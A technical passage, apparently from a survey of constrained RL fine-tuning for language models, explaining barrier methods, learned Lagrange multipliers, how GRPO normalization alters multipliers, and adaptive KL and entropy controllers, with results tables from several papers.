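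With t = 20, the weight is 0.0005 per token when responses average 100 tokens below the limit, 0.005 at 10 tokens below and 0.05 at one token below. If the correct multiplier is 0.005, the average settles about 10 tokens below the limit. Using those 10 tokens would have added about 0.05 to the reward, which matches the paper's bound of 1/t on the loss for each constraint. The proof assumes that a point where the Lagrangian's slope is zero is also its optimum, which is not generally true for neural networks.

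Raising t to 100 would cut the gap to two tokens, but *CSPO* points out that a larger t makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. In the earlier linear model of overshoot, with a = 0.5 and λ* = 1, the average length converges only if t is below 4, and it then settles more than 25 tokens under the limit. Smaller policy updates would allow a larger t and therefore a smaller gap.

Noise causes problems well before that point. If the true average is 10 tokens under the limit and the batch average has a standard error of 20 tokens, about 31% of batches will appear to be over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. The policy must also start strictly inside the limit. If a developer sets the limit at the reference model's average, the run starts at the boundary, where the barrier is infinite.

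In three robot tasks, with ten runs each, Liu and colleagues found that their barrier method earned more reward than CPO while keeping the constrained quantity lower. In another test, a robot collected apples and was allowed to hit an average of at most one bomb per episode. The initial policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. The average rose to about 1 with CPO and fell to about 0.25 with the barrier method, and both methods earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. The barrier still pushes the constrained quantity down when the policy is well inside the limit, which is useful for avoiding bombs but makes the method a poor way to hold a chosen level.

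Liu and colleagues find t by binary search, since reward and cost both increase with t. They report that the search takes only a few iterations and that one value worked for different limits on the same task. For a language model, testing each value could still require another training run.

### Keeping response length in a band

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, adapted the barrier to language models and tested it on response length. Their version is defined on both sides of the limit. For a violation z, it adds this penalty to the loss:

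B(z) = −μ·log(−z) if z ≤ −μ²

B(z) = z/μ + μ − μ·log(μ²) otherwise

Past the limit, the penalty follows a straight line instead of a logarithm, so it stays finite even when a noisy measurement lands there. The slope is μ/max(−z, μ²). Training starts with a large μ and repeatedly multiplies it by a constant factor below 1, which gradually turns a soft constraint into a nearly hard one. As μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the slope beyond the limit rises from 1 to 100, while the slope one unit inside falls from 1 to 0.01.

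This schedule doesn't depend on how much pressure is needed to satisfy the constraint. By the end, the barrier resembles a fixed penalty on violations with a very large coefficient, and is similarly unstable near the limit. Dhillon and colleagues calculate the weight from a moving average of the violation, which reduces the effect of noise. They acknowledge that convergence isn't guaranteed for a problem like theirs.

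The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate example answers from UltraChat, a large set of instructional conversations, while constraining the average length of the model's own responses to stay between a minimum and a maximum. The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability per token of the example answers. The paper calls this loss perplexity, although perplexity usually means its exponential.

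| Required band (tokens) | Average length | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–100 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 100–150 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |
| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 87.5–100 | 92.7 | 0.809 |
| 100–112.5 | 104.8 | 0.810 |
| 112.5–125 | 117.3 | 0.810 |

All ten averages fell inside their bands. A barrier can't express an exact target, because a band of zero width has no interior, but a narrow band can approximate one. In the four bands 12.5 tokens wide, the average finished within 1.7 tokens of the middle. The two barriers push in opposite directions and balance at the middle if nothing else favours longer or shorter responses.

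The loss rose by at most 0.006, but it measures how well the model predicts the example answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's own 64-token responses were as good as its 122-token ones. The test was also easier than RL fine-tuning. Imitation creates little pressure to keep lengthening responses, whereas a reward model that favours length creates that pressure throughout the run. The average length would then be closer to the upper limit than to the middle of the allowed range.

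Dhillon and colleagues compared their barrier method with learned multipliers only on constraints for helpfulness and harmlessness scores. In the three settings where they tested both, both methods met the constraints, but learned multipliers overshot the required scores. The loss was 0.814 to 0.820 with barriers and 0.822 to 0.825 with learned multipliers. They attribute the difference to the barrier method's better multipliers, and they found learned ones extremely sensitive to the learning rate. The barrier method requires choosing only the limits, a starting μ and a schedule for lowering μ before training.

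### Calculating the multiplier before training

With a KL penalty, the reference model's own responses contain enough information to estimate the correct multiplier, as the explicit dual function showed. Huang and colleagues turned this into a practical method, in which λ is fixed before training begins:

1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model.
2. Record the reward and the constrained attribute for each response.
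3. Find the λ that minimizes the dual function on this sample.
4. Train one model on the fixed combination of reward and attribute.

The first step of the experiment produced 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The stored scores for these responses can be reused for other targets and other values of the KL coefficient β, so trying a new target requires no new responses until the final training run.

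For that run, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs of responses by supervised learning. They scored each pair with the fixed combination and used the Bradley–Terry formula to pick a winner. PPO could in principle maximize that combination too, but they avoided it because RL can be unstable and sensitive to its settings.

The constraint required a safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin, so λ weighted a bonus. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model at each of eight values.

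| λ | Predicted change in safety score | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, counting the last, which is at its edge. In the other two, the model became slightly safer than predicted. Because λ was positive every time, complementary slackness implies that the average should land exactly on the limit. The table therefore also tests how well the method hits exact targets, and the results are good. To aim for an exact target in general, a developer would only need to allow λ to be negative as well.

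The method depends on the reference model already producing the kinds of response the target requires. Huang and colleagues found that the estimate of λ stabilized at around 600 prompts when the margin was reasonably large. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins, probably because small samples miss rare responses. If 1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are suitable, a sample of 128 has a 28% chance of containing none. The calculation then underestimates what the policy could do and overestimates the λ it needs.

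Errors in the reward or safety scores affect the result, but Huang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most proportional to the size of the error. Length can be measured without error because a program can count tokens exactly. A second version of their method replaces the separate scoring models with probabilities from models already trained on human preferences. It did slightly worse, which they attribute mainly to inaccurate probabilities.

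Each of Huang and colleagues' training runs took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, compared with the 20 hours on a more powerful one that Moskovitz and colleagues reported for constrained RLHF. Huang and colleagues say their method cuts training time by at least 25%. But DPO is also simpler to run than PPO, so fixing λ doesn't explain the whole reduction. Li and colleagues agree that calculating the multiplier in advance makes training more stable in practice.

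The method does not correct λ once training starts, so the attribute can stay off target, as in Khalifa and colleagues' biographies. It needs a KL coefficient β that is not too small. A developer who changes the reward, the prompts or β partway through has to solve for λ again.

### Correcting the multiplier between training runs

A slower alternative is to train a model for the current λ, measure its average, adjust λ and train again. *Constrained DPO*, a method from 2024, works this way. Huang and colleagues describe each round as relabeling pairs of responses with the current combination of reward and safety, fitting a policy to them, and moving λ in proportion to the violation. This is the earlier method that let λ go negative, so it suits an exact target better than an upper limit.

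Huang and colleagues object that every change in λ requires fitting the language model again and sampling new responses. Reweighting stored responses from the reference model gives the same information with much less compute if the network can represent the ideal policy. Otherwise, the two approaches give different answers, because reweighting finds the right λ for an ideal policy, while retraining shows what the actual network does with that λ.

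Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method that repeatedly maximizes the Lagrangian over the network's parameters and then takes a step on the dual function. In theory, such a method can find the best constrained policy up to an error caused by the network's limits, as in Paternain and colleagues' bound. The guarantee applies to policies trained to the optimum at a nearly correct λ, so it doesn't cover ordinary primal-dual training, which changes λ after a single policy step. According to Li and colleagues, it was an open question before their work how to design iterative updates whose final policy provably converges.

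The approach that takes the least compute may be to calculate λ from the reference model's responses, train once, and retrain only if the measured average is too far from the target. In Huang and colleagues' results, λ = 0.50 was meant to raise the safety score by 1.20, but the middle of the measured interval was about 1.58. Interpolating between that run and the one at λ = 0.35 suggests that 0.45 would have come closer to the target. But each measurement is uncertain by about ±0.3, which is nearly as large as the 0.38 error that retraining would correct.

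## Fitting a constraint into PPO and GRPO

In each training step with a constraint, the program samples responses, scores each one for the reward r and the attribute g, estimates the violation from the batch, updates λ, combines r and g into one advantage per response, and then updates the policy. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they combine r and g, and GRPO's standard formula changes what λ means.

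### Estimating the violation and updating λ

Under GRPO, the estimated violation is noisier than it would be with the same number of independent responses, because several responses share each prompt and tend to have similar lengths. Suppose average length has a standard deviation of 300 tokens across prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 150. The batch average then has a standard error of 15 tokens with 512 responses to 512 different prompts, but 38 tokens with eight responses to each of 64 prompts. If the target is the reference model's average length, a developer can remove much of this noise by recording that model's average length on each prompt in advance, then averaging each response's difference from it.

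Rare events are harder to measure. In one experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) limit two kinds of violation to a rate of 1% and collect 64 episodes per update. If each episode counts once and the true rate is exactly 1%, about 53% of batches contain no violation of a given kind. λ falls after those batches and rises after the others. A small dual step size averages this out over many batches, but λ then responds more slowly.

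Some pipelines discard groups whose responses all earned the same reward, since these groups have no effect on an ordinary GRPO update. The program should measure the constraint violation before discarding any groups. Otherwise λ will control the average over an unrepresentative set of prompts.

The order of the updates also matters. Stooke and colleagues update λ first and then train the policy with the new value. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy with the old λ and updates λ afterwards. In the earlier linear model, the swings stayed the same size when λ was updated first and grew when the policy was updated first.

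### Combining the signals in PPO

Some early constrained methods trained a single value function on the combined score r − λg, so its predictions became outdated whenever λ changed. Suppose responses have an average reward of 1 and an average length of 300 tokens. At λ = 0.001 per token, the value function learns to predict 0.7. If λ rises to 0.002, the average score drops to 0.4, but the prediction stays near 0.7 until the value function adjusts. Until then, an average response has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the update lowers the probability of good and bad responses alike.

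Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate value functions, also called critics, for the reward and the cost. In the example, the reward critic predicts 1 and the cost critic predicts 300, so the combined prediction becomes 1 − 0.002 × 300 = 0.4 as soon as λ changes. The critics can share a network. For their PPO baseline, Girgis and colleagues attached one small output layer per signal to a single 3-billion-parameter value network.

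The target b cancels out of the advantage because it adds the same λb to every response's score, and subtracting the expected score removes this constant. The target therefore influences the policy only through λ.

A large λ also makes the whole update larger, which can destabilize training. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, this gives the reward a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. With a language model, the developer has to divide the KL term too. If its coefficient β stays the same while the other terms are divided by ten, the KL term pulls the policy toward the reference model ten times more strongly relative to the reward.

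Dividing by 1 + λ works well only if reward and cost have similar scales. A price of 0.005 per token is the same as 0.5 per 100 tokens, but the divisor is 1.005 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Stooke and colleagues' solution is to multiply the cost gradient by

‖gradient of the reward‖ / ‖gradient of the cost‖,

so that both signals contribute equally at λ = 1. At a constrained optimum without a KL term, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient. The ratio is then λ* itself, and the learned multiplier should settle near 1 whatever the units. In a test with the point robot, the researchers scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, the three runs behaved very differently. With it, costs, returns and multipliers followed nearly the same course. For a language model, the method requires a separate gradient for each signal, and noise may dominate both norms.

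The ratio changes the units of λ, but λ can adapt because the ratio applies equally to every response in the batch. GRPO's normalization uses a different factor for each prompt, so a single λ cannot compensate for it.

### How GRPO's normalization changes the multiplier

The obvious way to add a constraint to GRPO is to compute S = r − λg for each response, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, σ_S. Write Z_r and Z_g for the reward and the attribute after standardizing each within the group. Since r minus its mean is σ_r·Z_r, and likewise for g, the advantage is

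A = (σ_r/σ_S)·Z_r − (λσ_g/σ_S)·Z_g.

Girgis and colleagues derive that, with several constraints, the effective weight on constraint k is λ_k·σ_k/σ_S, where σ_S depends on every multiplier and on the correlations among the signals.

In this example, four responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and lengths of 300, 100, 300 and 100 tokens. The standard deviations are 0.5 for reward and 100 tokens for length, and λ is the penalty per 100 tokens. The last column is for a second prompt, whose four responses have the same lengths but all have a reward of 1.

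| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on length | Weight on length if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |

On the first prompt, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 raises the weight on length by only 26% and cuts the weight on reward by 37%. Girgis and colleagues call this coupling, because changing one multiplier changes the weight on every signal.

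Within a group, coupling makes only the size of a prompt's update wrong. Both weights have the same denominator, so the update still points in the direction that λ specifies. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) makes the same observation about fixed reward weights. Adding up updates from different prompts does distort the trade-off. At λ = 0.1, the all-correct prompt pushes on length five times as hard as the mixed one, because the size of a penalty stops mattering when every response in a group is correct, as in Arora and Zanette's calculation. With an exact target, λ may cross zero, and the push would then flip from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other. A feedback controller can't work well if small changes in λ have either no effect or a very large one.

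### Standardizing each signal first

An alternative is to standardize the reward and the attribute separately and combine them afterwards:

A = Z_r − λZ_g.

On the all-correct prompt, the push on length is now proportional to λ. Two methods used this construction with fixed weights before anyone added a learned multiplier.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed standardizing each reward before adding them, to keep one from dominating another. They prove that GRPO's advantage correlates most with the signals that vary most. For two uncorrelated signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing first makes both 0.71. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from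 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the model answered in English. An AI judge preferred the ordinary GRPO model's translations to the original model's in 35.6% of comparisons, against 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

Standardizing removes any scale factor applied before it. This is convenient when reward models have arbitrary units, but it means λ has to multiply the attribute g after g is standardized. If a program standardizes λg instead, the size of λ has no effect.

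*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the responses differ more in quality in the second case. GDPO standardizes each reward within its group, adds the results, and normalizes the sums across the whole batch. The batch-wide division doesn't harm λ, for the same reason that the gradient ratio doesn't. In five runs that taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

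Fixed weights were still unreliable with GDPO. In mathematics training with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on that reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

The price of standardizing first is that λ no longer has one meaning across prompts. In the original units, each token costs

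λ·σ_r/σ_g.

At λ = 0.5, with a reward standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty per token is 0.0025 on a prompt where lengths vary by 100 tokens and 0.0005 on a prompt where they vary by 500. At the constrained optimum, the penalty per token is the same for every prompt, because otherwise the policy could gain reward by lengthening some responses and shortening others. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. λ still depends on the raw average, so training can reach the target, but it may give up more reward than necessary.

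Standardizing also causes a problem when responses differ very little. If four responses have 199, 200, 200 and 201 tokens, it turns one-token differences into strong training signals. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies gradient noise when rewards hardly vary. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) sets a minimum for the divisor that grows with the size of the returns. For length, a minimum of perhaps 20 tokens would serve the same purpose.

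With a yes-or-no attribute, standardizing costs within a group gives rare violations extra weight. If one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardized cost is 3.9. If eight break it, each of those eight has a standardized cost of 1. The extra weight is useful for enforcing a safety rule, but less useful when a developer wants 20% of answers to have bullet points.

### Experiments with learned multipliers in GRPO

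Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of calculation using learned multipliers. They also passed the multipliers through a softmax, which keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

In their first experiment, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent's battery runs down as it moves. The constraints limit lava contact and low battery to 1% each. When the program standardized first, both rates rose to about their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and the five runs stayed close together. When it combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The likely cause is groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, as on the all-correct prompt in the table. In a separate test with fixed weights and no battery penalty, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava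 contact close to its minimum.

The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four-second driving trajectories. The reward included progress and comfort. Three constraints each required 99% compliance: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on drivable ground and driving in the right direction. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, from 0 to 1. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a poor position or heading.

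| Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, standardized first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with learned multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardizing first did better than combining first in both stages, but PPO did best in stage 2, where its policy was also more cautious, with a progress score of 0.767 against 0.863. No version met the requirement for drivable ground on new scenes. In stage 1, compliance was 92.8% with standardizing first, 88.7% with combining first and 89.1% with PPO.

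In the combined-first run, the multiplier for drivable ground rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, but compliance stayed under 99% and progress kept improving. This looks like the reverse of the gridworld problem. If all 16 trajectories in a group stay on the road, progress is one of the few things that still vary, and dividing by σ_S restores it to nearly full weight.

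The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints set minimum rates for correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table shows correctness on test problems, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Model size | Required correctness | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardized first | GDPO | PPO with learned multipliers |
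|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 62.9% (297) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3B | 90% | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 77.0% (330) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7B | 95% | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 76.8% (127) | 89.1% (328) |

Standardizing first gave the highest correctness for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly higher and gave longer answers. The comparison with GDPO is only partly fair, because GDPO did not have to meet a correctness threshold. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the thresholds during training, and they attribute the lower test results to a small shift in performance. The standardized-first models fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points, but the combined-first 7B model fell short by 22, which seems too much to call a small shift. Neither this table nor the driving results include a measure of variation between runs.

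A language-model experiment in *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding an attribute at a stated level. A system prompt, which sets general rules for a chatbot, can conflict with what the user asks. *HIPO* maximizes a score for helping the user while requiring an average score of at least 0.7 for obeying the system prompt. It standardizes both scores within each group and multiplies the system-prompt score by a learned λ, which weights a bonus here because the constraint is a minimum.

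Before training, five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.56 and 0.68 on obeying the system prompt. Afterwards they scored 0.68 to 0.70 on test prompts with a conflict and 0.72 to 0.77 on those without one. The limit applied to the average over both kinds of prompt, which was slightly above 0.7 if they count equally. Four of the models scored 0.74 to 0.86 when trained on the system-prompt score alone, so λ did more than push the score upward. On prompts with a conflict, the 1.7B model's user-help score was 0.47 with the constraint and 0.22 when the reward left that score out. Both scores come from an AI judge, so how meaningful the target is depends on how good the judge is.

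Other groups have adopted the same construction. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) standardizes a clinical agent's reward and two costs separately before applying the multipliers. *AP-GRPO* (2026) does the same for speech reconstruction and calls the result approximate primal-dual optimization.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest way to restore λ's original meaning is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Lamb and colleagues do this with a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. They show that at the start of each update, before PPO-style clipping takes effect, the expected policy gradient is the Lagrangian's gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. For groups of eight, this is a constant 7/8, which the learning rate can absorb. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length. That division weakens the per-token penalty on long failed responses,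 so failed responses can grow longer and add to the drift that a length constraint has to counteract.

*Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains a model to sample from the distributions it states, does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, for a related reason. The size of the advantage measures how far the model is from its target, and dividing would remove that information.

Without the division, a large λ again produces large updates. Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty so that a successful attempt that exceeds its budget never scores below a failed attempt within budget. The capped penalty may be too weak to meet the limit, and they do not claim that it always does. They also point out that if every attempt in a group breaks the limit, subtracting the mean cancels a yes-or-no penalty, however large λ is. They therefore add a penalty that grows with the excess. A constraint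 on token count seldom has this problem, since lengths nearly always differ.

Some evidence favors keeping the division when weights are fixed. In the GDPO tool-calling experiment, GRPO without it reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the output format (0% correct). The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format signal may have been too weak. A learned multiplier would have kept raising the weight on format, as long as some responses in a group got it right. In the Japanese translation test, the version without division won 42.6% of comparisons, placing it between GRPO and MO-GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on prompts where rewards vary little.

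CorrGRPO is a compromise that keeps the combined score and changes only the divisor, which becomes the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the signals. For one reward and one penalty with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ). It does not depend on λ, so on an all-correct prompt the push on length is proportional to λ. But if longer answers earn more reward, the reward and the length penalty are negatively correlated, which makes the divisor smaller. At ρ = −0.9 it is 0.45, compared with 1.41 for uncorrelated signals, so updates are about three times as large on the prompts where reward and length conflict most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO and fixed weights averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

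Developers have no direct comparison of these options. Girgis and colleagues tested learned multipliers with both orders of standardizing, but always with the division, while Lamb and colleagues trained every policy without it.

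## Holding KL divergence and entropy at a target

As early as 2019, researchers fine-tuning language models with RL adjusted a coefficient to hold KL divergence at a chosen level. A year earlier, researchers training robots did the same for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are. For one next-token choice, entropy is −Σ p·ln p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.20 if two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%.

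### The adaptive KL coefficient

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 models with PPO and a KL penalty. Runs with the same coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target, such as 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and adjusted β during training:

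e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1·e)

At a KL of 8.8 nats, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error is 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update.

A standard multiplier update would add η(KL − target) to β, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' rule adds about 0.1·e to ln β. Because the errors accumulate in ln β, the rule is integral control in the terms used earlier and can overshoot in the same way, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller.

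Updating the logarithm of β changes β by percentages, so the constant 0.1 can stay the same across reward scales, whereas a standard update needs a step size matched to the scale of the reward. The drawback is that β changes slowly. With clipping, it needs at least 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. β also can't reach zero or turn negative, so the rule can enforce an upper limit on KL but can't reward a policy for moving away from the reference model.

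This controller weakens the KL penalty at the start of a run. KL starts at zero, so β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches its target. If that takes 50 updates, β is down to 36% of its initial value just when the penalty is needed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive KL control in which reward began to drop partway through because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward.

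Adaptive control did not remove the need for tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used it but still searched for an initial coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used human ratings to compare fixed coefficients. The best were around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 gave poor results.

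Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the KL penalty. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), keeping β at 0.001 in a second stage of training pulled the policy back to the reference model, and accuracy stopped improving. The released models used β = 0. Setting β to 0 also removes the KL term's damping effect on a learned multiplier.

### The temperature in Soft Actor-Critic

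Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control, maximizes reward plus α times entropy, where α is the *temperature*. The best temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore required the policy's average entropy to be at least a target H₀ and learned α as the multiplier:

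α ← α + η(H₀ − H),

where H is the current entropy. This is the standard update, with g = ln π and b = −H₀. The constraint applies to the average, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. A floor is enough because the policy with the highest reward is normally deterministic, so training pushes entropy down against the floor.

In theory, the policy should converge before each change in the temperature α. Haarnoja and colleagues instead alternated single gradient steps on the policy and α. This is guaranteed to converge only under convexity assumptions that neural networks violate, but it worked well in all their simulated environments, with five runs in each. They concluded that it effectively removed the need to tune the temperature.

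SAC also has a standard entropy target, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as minus the number of action dimensions. A robot with eight motors, for example, gets a target of −8. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions but not for a choice among tokens, so language models need a different rule.

### Why entropy collapses in reasoning runs

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Entropy falls to 0.42 if training raises the likelier token to 85%, and rises to 0.56 if it raises the rarer one to 25%. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) shows that entropy falls when advantages correlate with log-probabilities. This correlation is common because a pretrained model already tends to give correct answers more probability.

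Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that entropy fell under GRPO even though its advantages average zero within each group. Their model was consistently more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, so reinforcing the correct responses lowered entropy more than discouraging the wrong ones raised it.

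Reusing data speeds up entropy collapse. In the Skywork experiments, taking two or four gradient steps per batch drove entropy to very small values within a few training steps, whereas taking one step reduced it gradually. Petrenko and colleagues report that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy with two passes over each batch.

Part of the entropy collapse came from rounding. When software stores log-probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, the ratio of new to old probabilities comes out slightly too high on average. PPO-style clipping then stops increases in probability too early and decreases too late, which lowers entropy. In a run with DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clipping limit, correcting the rounding and switching to another 16-bit format made entropy rise rapidly instead of collapsing. An entropy bonus tuned before that correction would have pushed entropy in the wrong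 direction afterwards.

Entropy collapse matters because a model that keeps sampling the same answers has little left to learn from. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one task and then another, and those that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second. But more entropy isn't always better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, and a method with one of the lowest final entropies had one of the highest accuracies.

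### Why a fixed entropy bonus does too little or too much

The Skywork researchers tested an entropy bonus with five coefficients. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005 and the three higher values, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. In another test, with a coefficient of 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, entropy steadily fell on one mathematics dataset and rose on another.

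The usable range is so narrow partly because the vocabulary is large. Suppose one token earns Δ more reward than each of 100,000 others. The policy that maximizes reward plus α times entropy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = Δ/15, it picks the good token 97% of the time. Raising α by two thirds, to Δ/9, cuts this to 7%. If there were only one other token, raising α by two thirds from Δ/3 would cut it only from 95% to 86%.

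Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus. The bound grows with vocabulary size, response length and the scarcity of good responses. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer than five were. A KL penalty largely avoids this problem because the reference model gives unsuitable tokens almost no probability.

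A coefficient can also stop working during a run. In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a constant bonus, entropy was stable early on but fluctuated drastically after step 200. To fix this, Shen calculates entropy over only the more likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient when that entropy leaves a chosen band. Shen also keeps the coefficient between two bounds, which limits overshoot.

### Controllers for language-model entropy

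The Skywork report's adaptive rule starts the entropy bonus coefficient c at 0. After each step, c rises by 0.005 if entropy is below 0.2 and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below 0.2. A single increment is as large as one of the fixed coefficients that made entropy explode, so switching the bonus on and off probably matters more than the exact value of c. The published formula also has no floor at zero, so a long period above the target would make c negative, and the bonus would become a penalty on entropy once entropy fell below the target.

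With this rule, the entropy of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally stayed at or above 0.2 throughout training. With four gradient steps per batch, the rule kept entropy from collapsing and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable, and the report recommends against using it there. With one step per batch, the rule may not have been essential. A run without entropy control scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps, and its overall results were close to those of the released 7B model.

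Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, apply proportional-integral control to the responses' weights instead of adding a bonus. They multiply the loss by 1 + α for responses with a positive advantage and by 1 − α for those with a negative one, where

α = 1·(H − H₀) + 0.01·(sum of earlier values of H − H₀).

The final version reweights only tokens with a probability above 95%, which affect entropy most. With a target of 0.1 and a current entropy of 0.05, the proportional part of α is −0.05. If the shortfall lasts 100 steps, the integral part adds another −0.05.

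Yang and colleagues prove that the proportional term is enough when every update uses fresh responses, and that the integral term is also needed when data is reused. The first result must depend heavily on its assumptions, because at the target the proportional term is zero and training is ordinary GRPO, which lost entropy in their experiments.

In those experiments, GRPO's entropy dropped substantially after 1,000 steps, Skywork's rule kept entropy above the target, and EntroPIC held it near 0.1 throughout. Proportional control alone failed to hold the target with reused data. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

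| Method | Fresh responses | Reused responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork's adaptive bonus | 56.9% | not tested |
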